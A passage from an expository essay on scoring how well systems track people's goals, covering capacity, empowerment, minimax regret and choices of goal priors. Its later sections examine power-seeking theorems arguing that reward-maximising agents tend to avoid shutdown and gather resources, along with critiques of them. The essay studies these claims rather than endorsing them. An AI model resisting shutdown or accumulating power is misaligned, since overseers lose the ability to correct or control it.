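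Capacity does have one advantage over a score based on equal probabilities, which is that duplicating a goal doesn't change it. When the second evaluator split the back-door goal into seven, the two robots' scores diverged, but their capacities stay at 1.585 bits. The duplicate goals produce no new results, so the distribution that maximizes the information can divide one probability among them in any way.

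But the maximum also ignores goals that a system serves badly, because it is calculated with the goal distribution that gives the system its highest score. Suppose Robot A's owner starts asking it to turn off the gas, and the robot responds by doing one of its three usual jobs at random. At the distribution that gives 1.585 bits, this new goal has a divergence of 0, so the algorithm would give it no probability. The robot could respond the same way to a hundred other requests without lowering its capacity.

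Capacity is more useful as an upper limit. No choice of probabilities can produce a higher score, so a low capacity can rule out high attainment, just as a low score can. An evaluator who doesn't want to run the algorithm can use a cruder limit, which *Bounded Guaranteed Algorithms for Concave Impurity Minimization Via Maximum Likelihood* (2022) credits to Boyd and Chiang. For each state, she finds the highest probability that any goal gives it, then adds up these probabilities and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. This gives exactly 1.585 bits for Robot A, and 1.85 bits for the repaired robot, whose true capacity is 1.68.

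The maximum also has a second meaning. Suppose someone who doesn't know the goal has to forecast the state of the house by giving a probability to each state. The divergence between the true row of the response table and this forecast measures, in bits, how much worse the forecast is than one made by somebody who knows the goal. The capacity is the smallest limit on this shortfall that a forecaster can guarantee for every goal. For Robot A, a forecast of 1/3 for each state falls short by 1.585 bits whatever the owner wants. Any other forecast gives some state less than 1/3, so it falls short by more if the goal leads to that state.

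### Equal probabilities as a stand-in

Finding the capacity takes a computer program, and the distribution that achieves it can look odd to readers. It would be simpler if equal probabilities gave nearly the same score.

With two goals, equal probabilities lose at most 0.011 bits compared with the capacity, as Shulman and Feder (2004) show in *The uniform distribution as a universal prior*. They also cite an earlier result that the loss is at most 6% of the capacity. The worst case is a table known as a Z-channel, in which one goal always leads to the same state and the other sometimes leads there by mistake. The robot with the unreliable back door has a table of this kind. Equal probabilities give it 0.311 bits instead of 0.322, which is close to the largest possible loss.

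The loss can be much larger when there are many goals. Suppose there are 100 goals, and a robot calls the fire brigade when its owner reports a fire but tidies the kitchen in response to every other request. With equal probabilities the robot scores only 0.081 bits, because 99 of the 100 requests lead to the same result. Its capacity is 1 bit, which it reaches when half of all requests are about fires. Equal probabilities lose 92% of that capacity.

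*Achieving near-Capacity on Large Discrete Memoryless Channels with Uniform Distributed Selected Input* (Mezghani, 2010) deals with the same problem in radio transmission by using only some of the available signals, with equal probability. An evaluator who kept only the fire and one other goal would get the full 1 bit. This suits an engineer, who can choose which signals to send, but an evaluator can't choose what people want. Here she would have excluded 98 goals that the robot gets wrong or does only by luck.

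Equal probabilities approximate capacity well for two goals but sometimes very badly for a hundred. But capacity may not be the right figure to approximate. In the fire example, the robot ignores nearly everything its owner says, and 0.081 bits describes it more fairly than capacity does.

### Empowerment, a capacity without goals

Some researchers avoid assigning probabilities to goals by using measures that don't depend on goals. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to future states. It measures how much an agent could affect the world, whatever the agent wants. An assistant could in principle try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing any of her goals.

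A goal can affect events only through what the person does, so a goal-tracking score can never exceed her empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it can fall far below it. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an assistant chooses which of two sets of controls works. One set is a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 options per step and 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

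| Controls that work | Empowerment | Goal-tracking score | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 | None |
| Goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

An assistant that maximises her empowerment will therefore give her the switches. Adding more switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

Empowerment may work better in real environments than in this one, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed to make it fail. Across their 1,000 random environments, average empowerment was 0.585 bits, and the average goal-tracking score was 85% of that. The two measures picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. But every outcome in that simulation was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. People's goals usually concern only a few of the world's many features. For example, an owner cares whether the room is clean, but not where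 each speck of dust lies.

The definition of empowerment still contains a maximum over distributions of behaviour, although it appears to do away with a distribution over goals. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) explains how this works for agents that learn skills, which are numbered ways of behaving. In theory, the agent should choose how often to use each skill. Calculating the best choice is intractable, so most methods fix the probabilities of the skills and train the behaviour instead. The paper also notes that the theoretical optimum uses only extreme skills. If a robot has one skill for reaching the kitchen and another for reaching the lounge, a third skill that leads to either room at random gets no probability.

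Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that an agent whose skills are fixed to be equally likely can still reach the maximum, because it can relabel them. If the best distribution uses some behaviour half the time, training can assign half of the skill numbers to it. This doesn't carry over to an owner's goals, because "lock the back door" already means something to her, and a robot doesn't help her by assigning the phrase to a different job.

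Ji and colleagues also ask whether empowerment helps an agent with tasks that it will learn about only later. They separate two quantities that other researchers sometimes confuse. Potential empowerment is the control that an agent could exercise from its current state, while effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of skills actually exercises. A hiker maximises potential empowerment by staying at the top of the mountain, where every trail is open, but maximises effective empowerment by going down a different trail for each skill. Geometrically, the equal-divergence condition places the average distribution over future states at the centre of the distributions that the agent can bring about, with the capacity as the radius. States with the highest potential empowerment therefore have the largest radius.

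When the number of states is finite, Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to an unknown reward function. The guarantee requires a distribution over reward functions that favours no direction, which roughly means that no kind of reward is more likely than another. Otherwise, a state with high empowerment may offer no ability to adapt. With continuous states, even a state with unlimited empowerment can offer almost none. So although empowerment is defined without goals, its usefulness depends on an assumption about which goals are likely.

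One version of the argument uses no distribution over rewards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved in 2022 that skills learned by maximising mutual information give an agent the best starting point against an opponent who picks the worst reward for it. Such an agent resembles the forecaster who prepares for the least favourable goal. The result assumes a particular procedure for adapting to the reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that these skills don't include the best behaviour for every reward function.

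### Reporting a range

An evaluator can use a set of plausible distributions instead of choosing one or considering every possible one. Suppose her experts agree that the two rooms are equally likely and that the two doors are equally likely, but their estimates of m, the share of requests that are for rooms, range from 0.3 to 0.7. Robot A and Robot B then have the same range of scores, from 1.18 to 1.585 bits.

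The identical ranges are misleading because the robots score well at different values of m. Robot A scores 0.4 bits higher than Robot B when m is 0.7 and 0.4 bits lower when m is 0.3. An evaluator comparing two systems should calculate the difference between their scores under each distribution and report the range of those differences. This can also show that one system scores higher throughout, even when the separate ranges overlap. If m lies between 0.55 and 0.9, Robot A scores between 1.37 and 1.585 bits and Robot B between 0.57 and 1.44, but Robot A scores at least 0.1 bits higher at every value of m in this interval.

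The lowest score is easy to find if the set has corners. Suppose each of the four jobs has a probability between 0.15 and 0.35. The set of possible distributions then has six corners, in each of which two jobs have a probability of 0.35 and the other two 0.15. Since the score is concave, its lowest value is always at a corner, so six calculations are enough:

| More likely jobs | Number of corners | Score A | Attainment A |
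|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms | 1 | 1.58 | 0.85 |
| One room and one door | 4 | 1.44 | 0.65 or 0.85 |
| Both doors | 1 | 1.18 | 0.65 |

The lowest and highest attainment are also at corners of the set, because attainment is a plain weighted average. The highest score may lie inside the set, and finding it takes a search like the one for capacity.

Someone still has to choose the limits, and the lowest score is sensitive to them. If the experts will say only that each job has a probability of at least 0.05, Robot A's lowest score falls from 1.18 to 0.57 bits. With no lower limit, it falls to 0 again. I think the limits of 0.15 and 0.35 are much like any other prior here, in that experts may or may not be able to defend them with evidence. The range also records how far the experts disagree.

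### The worst-served goal and the largest regret

The worst case makes more sense as a score for attainment than for mutual information. The lowest average attainment that any goal distribution can give is the attainment of the worst-served goal, since the least favourable distribution puts all its probability on that goal. This is 0 for Robots A and B and 0.8 for the repaired robot, so it at least distinguishes a robot that sometimes fails from one that never does one of its jobs.

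However, a single impossible goal prevents this measure from distinguishing between systems. If the back door's lock is broken, every robot's lowest attainment is 0. Decision theorists deal with this by using regret, the gap between what a system achieves and the best that any system could achieve in the same case. Savage's minimax-regret rule, from 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

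Suppose the back door's lock only sticks, and the best possible robot could lock it 30% of the time and do every other job perfectly. A buyer is comparing three new robots:

| Robot | Attainment for kitchen, lounge and front door | Attainment for back door | Average over equally likely jobs | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
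| F | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each rule leads to a different choice. Robot D has the highest average, Robot E the highest minimum and Robot F the smallest regret. Choosing by the minimum means accepting a robot that fails at 40% of the easy jobs to do slightly better at a hard one. Minimax regret avoids that without any probabilities, but the buyer has to know the best possible result for each goal. The rule also counts a shortfall of 0.1 on the back door as no worse than one of 0.1 on the lounge, unless the buyer weights the goals by how much they matter.

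Developers can use the same rules when they don't know what situations a system will meet. The standard method, domain randomisation, trains a system on situations drawn from a fixed distribution and maximises its average reward. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed distribution with an opponent that keeps searching for situations in which the system's regret is high. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this helps with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

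Their main example is a mouse in a maze. The developer wants it to find cheese. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1, and it is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this one. If the cheese is somewhere else in 95% of later mazes, the mouse can lose up to 0.95 on average.

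An opponent trying to maximise regret would move the cheese away from the corner, because this mouse then has a regret of 1. Some policy finds the cheese in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore on average under any distribution of mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this limit on regret for systems that can see which situation they are in, and a slightly weaker one for those that can't. If the opponent only approximately maximises regret, the limit gets worse in proportion to the opponent's error.

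They then compared domain randomisation with several regret-based methods in randomly generated grid worlds. Domain randomisation produced systems that pursued the wrong goal. The regret-based methods, especially the more advanced ones, were more robust, but they sometimes failed too and did not always find a policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The proof applies to ideal training, so these failures don't contradict it, but they show that a developer can't yet rely on its guarantee.

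An evaluator is uncertain about the goal, but this work deals only with uncertainty about the situation. The opponent varies the maze, while the goal stays the same and the reward is assumed to measure it correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. In Lavaland, for example, an opponent that added lava to the training map would find no regret in a robot that drove through it, because the designer's written reward gave lava no weight. Minimax regret can replace a distribution over situations, but someone still has to know what people want in each situation.

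### Attainment, one goal at a time

The remaining approach is to ask of each goal how well a person could attain it if she had it. This needs a model of how she would act on each goal, but no probability that she has it. Heitzig and Potham calculate the answer step by step. In a state that satisfies the goal, attainment is 1. In any other state where the interaction continues, it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma \; \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

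Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over what might happen next. If γ is 0.9, a job that takes three steps and succeeds 80% of the time has an attainment of 0.9³ × 0.8, or about 0.58.

An evaluator could publish these figures, one per goal. Readers would then see that Robot A fails on the back door and Robot B on the lounge, which neither the scores nor the capacities showed. But the figures don't rank the robots, since each does better on a goal where the other fails. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has the same problem after ruling out any measure of human power that depends on a distribution over reward functions. Without such a distribution, one situation gives a person more power than another only if she can do at least as well in it whatever she values. A person who is wealthy but housebound can't be ranked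 against one who is poor but mobile, because each can do things that the other can't. Oberman notes that turning such comparisons into a single number always takes some further input. In the paper's working index of disempowerment, that input is the utility function the person had before she began taking an AI system's advice.

Heitzig and Potham do produce a single number, the measure of power that can grow when someone splits a goal into variants:

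$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

If every job is either certain or impossible and we ignore discounting, Robots A and B each let their owner attain three goals, which gives her 1.585 bits of power. Robot C lets her attain none, so the sum is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Unlike capacity, this measure can therefore detect a robot that does everything wrong.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. One of these, neutrality, takes the place of a goal distribution by requiring power to depend only on how many goals have each level of attainment, not on which goals they are. A goal that the owner has every day therefore counts as much as one that she will never have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the formula equals log₂ N plus the logarithm of the probability of success when the goal comes from a uniform distribution, if each goal's chance of success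 is its attainment to the power ζ. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, that probability is the chance that a person with a randomly chosen goal would succeed at it twice in a row.

Another axiom requires the score to reward reliability. Suppose one robot does each of the four jobs half the time, and another always does two of them and never does the others. Average attainment is 0.5 for both, but with ζ = 2 the first gives its owner log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits of power and the second gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Scoring the second robot higher is reasonable if she can plan around its reliability, but less so if she needs the two jobs it never does.

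Heitzig and Potham reverse this preference when they combine the power of different people, because there they protect whoever has least. A parameter ξ sets how strong that protection is. If everyone starts with 1 bit of power, no gain to one other person can make up for cutting someone's power to 0 when ξ = 1, and no gains to three others can when ξ = 2. So an evaluator with a list of goals must also decide whether they are one person's possible goals or the goals of several people.

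Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could later learn which goals a person actually has, and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by the probability of each goal. This average would distinguish Robot A from Robot B. Each robot is either certain to complete a given job or unable to do it, so its weighted average equals its attainment under the goal distribution. If requests are split evenly between the rooms and evenly between the doors, Robot A scores higher when most requests are for rooms, and Robot B scores higher when most are for doors.

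## Whether any distribution over goals can be justified

Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a goal distribution only when someone uses it to distinguish Robot A from Robot B. An evaluator who needs to rank the robots has to choose probabilities for the goals, and may have to defend them to people who prefer the lower-ranked robot. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several general rules for choosing such probabilities.

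### Equal probabilities and maximum entropy

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to options that nothing known distinguishes. Suppose an evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes the four household jobs, but gives the kitchen a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. If someone swapped the names of the kitchen and the lounge, her knowledge would stay the same but her probabilities would have to change. Only equal probabilities avoid this inconsistency.

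In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes extended the rule to people who know a little. They should choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what they know. Suppose the robot takes 10 minutes to tidy a room and 1 minute to lock a door, and the evaluator knows only that the average request takes 7.3 minutes. Rooms must then make up 70% of requests. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each of the two rooms a probability of 0.35 and each of the two doors 0.15, because an uneven split within either pair would lower the entropy.

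This choice also minimizes the evaluator's worst-case average penalty if she has to forecast the owner's goal and is scored by log loss. Under log loss, her penalty is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability she gave to the goal that the owner turns out to have. With the maximum-entropy forecast, her average penalty is 1.88 bits, however requests divide between the two rooms and between the two doors. With any other forecast, her average penalty would be higher for at least one division that fits her information.

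The rule can give conflicting answers when goals form a continuous range. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's ends are random points on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity.

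The same thing can happen with an owner's goals. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the owner wants the robot to cross the house in some time between 1 and 3 minutes. If she spreads probability evenly over times, the chance that the owner wants a crossing in under 2 minutes is 1/2. The same goals can be expressed as speeds from 20 to 60 crossings an hour, and if she spreads probability evenly over speeds, the chance is 3/4.

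Jaynes answered Bertrand in 1973 by looking for symmetries. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so moving or shrinking the circle shouldn't change the answer, and only 1/2 meets this requirement. Similarly, for the robot, an evaluator who sees no reason to prefer times to speeds can spread probability evenly over the logarithm of either, which gives a chance of 0.63 in both cases.

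A symmetry like this is hard to find among household jobs. Geometry doesn't make a job at the back door interchangeable with one in the lounge, and splitting one job into seven still changes the probabilities that an equal division assigns. Anyone who has lived in a house also knows something that distinguishes the jobs, so an evaluator who claims complete ignorance is usually ignoring some of what she knows.

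### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed a different rule in 1979. His reference prior is the distribution under which the observer should expect to learn the most from the data, so that her conclusions depend as little as possible on what she assumed. Berger, Bernardo and Sun formally defined it in 2009, based on an unlimited number of repetitions of the experiment. Everyone who applies the rule to the same experiment gets the same distribution, and it usually doesn't matter whether they describe the unknown quantity as a time or a speed.

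For an evaluator, though, the experiment is the system under test. The information she expects to gain from the data is the mutual information between the goal and the state, so for a single observation the reference prior is the distribution that reaches capacity. Robot A's reference prior puts 1/3 on each room and 1/6 on each door, if the doors share their probability equally, and Robot B's swaps these values. Each robot scores 1.585 bits on its own reference prior and 1.252 on the other's, so which robot scores higher depends on whose prior the evaluator uses.

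Repeating the experiment doesn't settle this, because Robot A's behavior will never reveal which door its owner wanted. For other systems, the reference prior depends on the number of repetitions. The robot that locks the back door only half the time has a reference prior of 0.4 on the back door for one observation. This rises to 0.5 with unlimited repetitions of the same request, because an observer would eventually see it lock the back door if that was the goal.

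An evaluator could instead choose one experiment in advance and use its reference prior for every system. The obvious choice is an ideal robot that does every job correctly. This robot's behaviour always reveals the goal, so the mutual information equals H(G), which is highest when every goal on the list has the same probability. The evaluator is then applying the principle of indifference, and her result again depends on how she wrote the list.

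### Giving simpler goals more weight

When goals are programs, there can be infinitely many of them, and no distribution can give infinitely many goals the same positive probability. A simplicity prior avoids this problem by giving each goal a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. The length of that description depends on the programming language or, in theoretical work, on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) is used.

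This choice does little harm to prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, considers a forecaster who uses such a prior to predict a sequence of zeros and ones generated by some program. The forecaster makes a limited number of errors, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant, which comes from the length of a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs.

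A few extra errors hardly matter in a long sequence, but each bit of the translator can double or halve a goal's weight in a weighted average. Suppose one language describes the kitchen in 1 bit, the lounge in 2 and each door in 3, which gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Robot A then scores 1.5 bits and Robot B 1.06. Another language might describe the back door in 1 bit, the front door in 2 and each room in 3, and then Robot A would score 1.06 bits and Robot B 1.5.

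Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied Legg-Hutter intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI is a theoretical agent defined to maximise this average. But if the evaluator uses a simplicity prior based on a different universal Turing machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior.

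Theorists have tried to rule out the bad machines, for example by allowing only those that a short program can simulate on an agreed reference machine. Leike points out in his thesis that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Even if everyone agreed on a machine, an evaluator would still have to explain why people should want things that are easy to program, since a goal like "keep the dog happy" is short in English but would probably take a very long program to specify.

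### Frequencies and personal beliefs

Counts of real requests are evidence of what people want, but every robot owner belongs to many groups, and those groups may want different things. Suppose people who live in flats want the back door locked on 5% of evenings, while dog owners want it locked on 40%. If an evaluator has no records for dog owners who live in flats, she can't tell from these figures which one to use for them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. She can often solve it by specifying what the score is for. For example, a landlord buying robots for a block of flats cares about the tenants of that block, whether or not they have dogs.

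Subjective Bayesians, following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person reveals through the bets she would accept. They require only that her beliefs be consistent, and don't look for a uniquely correct distribution. Suppose she would pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if the owner wants the kitchen tidied, and the same for each of the other three jobs. She would spend £1.20 on the four tickets and get back £1 whatever the owner wanted. She avoids such a certain loss if her probabilities add up to 1.

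However, an evaluator can be consistent and still be 99% sure that every owner wants the lounge tidied. Subjective Bayesians reply that experience will correct her, because log loss heavily penalises people who are confident and wrong. Log loss also gives her no reason to lie about her beliefs, since she expects the smallest loss when she reports her actual probabilities. But experience can correct her only if she finds out what owners wanted, and for some goals, such as the anxious owner's five checks of the front door, nobody may ever find out.

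### The right distribution for a stated question

An observer who forecasts the goal expects a log loss of H(G) bits before she sees the house and H(G|S) bits afterward. The goal-tracking score is the difference, or how much she expects seeing the house to reduce her loss. If the score is meant to measure this, her own beliefs are the correct input, and nobody has to show that every reasonable person would share them. This interpretation also explains why Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assign the distribution to the person who infers the goal.

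An auditor's expectation of how much she will learn can still be wrong. Suppose she assigns probability 0.45 to each of the two room jobs and 0.05 to each of the two door jobs, but the owner in fact wants all four equally often. She expects to learn 1.37 bits from Robot A and 0.57 from Robot B. With either robot, her log loss will actually fall by an average of 2.24 bits, because she starts out badly wrong about the doors and what she learns from either robot corrects the error. A company that wants to predict how much its auditors will learn therefore needs the true frequencies of the jobs as well as the auditors' beliefs.

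A robot's owner mostly wants to know how often it will do as she asks. For her, the correct input is how often she will want each job, and the correct measure is attainment. An auditor who monitors the robot through its logs might want to know how much an observer would learn, but most people who ask about alignment don't.

If she asks how much harm to expect, even those two things aren't enough. Let c(g,s) be the cost of ending up in state s when she wanted g. Then

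$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_g p(g)\sum_s p(s \mid g)\,c(g,s)$$

Suppose an unlocked back door costs her £500 on average, because burglars sometimes find it, and an untidy lounge costs £1. If 90% of her requests are about rooms and 10% are about doors, with each group split evenly between its two options, Robot A leaves the back door unlocked in 5% of cases and Robot B leaves the lounge untidy in 45%. The expected harm per request is £25 for Robot A and 45p for Robot B, even though Robot A scores 0.8 bits higher. Robot A would do less harm than Robot B only if she wanted the lounge tidied more than 500 times as often as she wanted the back door locked.

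An evaluator can account for the burglars by raising the probability of the back door when calculating expected harm, because the formula uses a goal's probability and its harm only as a product. But in a goal-tracking score, the higher probability would describe an observer who thinks people ask for the back door very often, so it is better to record the harm separately.

The table compares the candidates on three tests. A distribution passes the second test if splitting a goal into variants doesn't change that goal's total probability.

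| Basis for the distribution | Fixed before the system is seen | Unchanged by relisting goals | Tied to a stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference or maximum entropy | Yes | No | Partly, since it limits the worst log loss |
| Reference prior | No, unless one experiment serves for all systems | Yes, for variants the system treats alike | Yes, but the purpose is to learn from data |
| Simplicity prior | Yes, once someone picks a machine | No | Yes for prediction, no for scoring |
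| Observed frequency | Yes, if the counts come from earlier users | Yes, since variants share the count | Only if the purpose determines the population |
| Personal belief | Yes, if the person writes it down first | Yes, if the person is consistent | Not by itself |
| Beliefs of a named observer, for log loss | Yes, if the observer writes them down first | Yes, if the observer is consistent | Yes |

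Passing the second test doesn't protect the normalised score, which can still fall when a finer list raises H(G).

### Counting permutations in the power-seeking theorems

AI safety researchers disagree about what can be concluded from a distribution over goals that nobody has justified. Their dispute concerns the AI system's own goals rather than those of the people it serves, but the same rules and objections apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would mostly pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. To prove something like it, researchers have to specify which goals are possible and define "mostly".

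Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat goals as reward functions that give each state a number. They define an agent's power in a state s as the average reward it could earn from then on, over a distribution D of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a permanently switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

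These values depend on D. If only being switched off earns a reward, the switched-off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and instead make a claim that covers every distribution. They take any D, consider all the ways of swapping rewards between states, and count how many of the resulting distributions favour each option.

For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off permanently, or stay on and settle in either the workshop or the garden. It values being off at 3, the workshop at 2 and the garden at 1, so it switches itself off. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three outcomes. Being off is worth 3 in two of them, and in the other four the robot does better by staying on.

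The same count applies to someone's uncertainty about the robot. Suppose an engineer knows that the robot values only one of the three outcomes, and is 99% sure that this outcome is being off, with the other 1% divided equally between the workshop and the garden. Swapping the outcomes produces a second distribution that assigns 99% to the workshop and a third that assigns 99% to the garden. Under two of the three distributions, the robot probably values an outcome in which it stays on.

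Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Under certain conditions, if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, then for any starting distribution, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as the second. They conclude that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive over dying at once, even though most are unrelated to the game's score. They also conjecture that sufficiently patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

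Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the argument doesn't need a perfect optimiser. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many decision-making procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The remaining dispute is mostly about the permutations.

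### Whether most permutations means most likely

The engineer is 99% sure that her robot will switch itself off, and the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind, because it counts distributions without assigning a probability to any of them. The step from "most permutations favour staying on" to "the robot will probably stay on" requires treating the permutations as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again.

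Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the underlying problem designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given the choices that designers will make, but the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices. Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suggest that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that the theorems don't establish this difficulty, so it needs a separate argument.

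In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the objection with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, three quarters of the permutations of the values favour a crime, but the longer list doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

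The strength of the analogy depends on whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and cites its refusal as evidence that language models understand moral limits. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to act, but the permutation count is no better evidence for the opposite view.

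Thorstad's other main example is a version of the relisting problem. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the robot with the workshop and the garden had ten Dreamland states instead of one off state, ten of its twelve states would be in Dreamland, so the highest reward would fall there in five sixths of the permutations. Most permutations would then favour entering Dreamland, whereas two thirds favoured staying out of the single off state.

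A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then engineers could prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that produced the original conclusion about shutdown.

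### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supplies the probabilities that the permutation count lacks. Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and makes three assumptions about how well each possible world would satisfy them:

- The expected satisfaction is the same for every world.
- Satisfaction is as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it.
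- Learning how well some worlds satisfy Sia reveals nothing about the others.

So in any single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Some acts become more likely to be chosen than others only when there are three or more options. If we also assume that Sia's satisfaction with worlds follows a bell curve, and that each act leads to its own set of worlds, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. For example, suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and each of two others leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. Sia has about a 40% chance of choosing the certain act and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others. Averaging over four worlds tends to cancel out extremes, so an uncertain act is less likely to be either the best or the worst option.

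Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping current desires and, in sequences of decisions, a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. The second is consistent with Turner and colleagues' results. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Self-improvement, for example, could leave more to chance, because a cleverer Sia might make choices that the present Sia can't predict. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

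The third assumption is open to the Dreamland objection. Two worlds that differ only in which sheep Sia counts first would satisfy nearly any realistic agent about equally, but Gallow's model treats them as unrelated.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doesn't assume this independence. Tarsney requires a distribution that makes every permutation of an agent's utilities equally likely, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally. These conditions are meant to express ignorance about the agent's goals. Under them, the agent is more likely to choose an option that adds to what it could bring about and takes nothing away. It will almost certainly choose an option that extends what it can do in every direction.

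Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, in which case these conditions may not settle which option is more likely. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives it one of the other three at random. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility of the first option | Expected utility of the second option |
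|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent chooses the first option if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. Making every permutation equally likely doesn't remove this difference, because permuting an agent's utilities never changes how many outcomes it likes. Tarsney proves that, as a result, no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict, under every distribution that meets the conditions, which option such an agent is more likely to choose.

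Tarsney thinks the results are more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive for almost any goal. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random.

The permutation argument therefore shows that in environments where staying on leaves more options open, at least as many permutations of any reward distribution favour staying on as favour shutdown. A designer who wants a system that accepts shutdown can't rely on arbitrary rewards to produce one. The argument doesn't give the probability that a particular system will resist shutdown, which depends on how its designers trained it. It also doesn't show that a system seeking power will harm anyone. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve goals, and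 Thorstad points out that its goal might be to save the whales.

### Leaving out the prior

Oberman, writing about AI systems that can only give advice, considers the distribution over rewards the weak point of these theorems and defines power without one. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for each thing they might value, whatever the adviser says.

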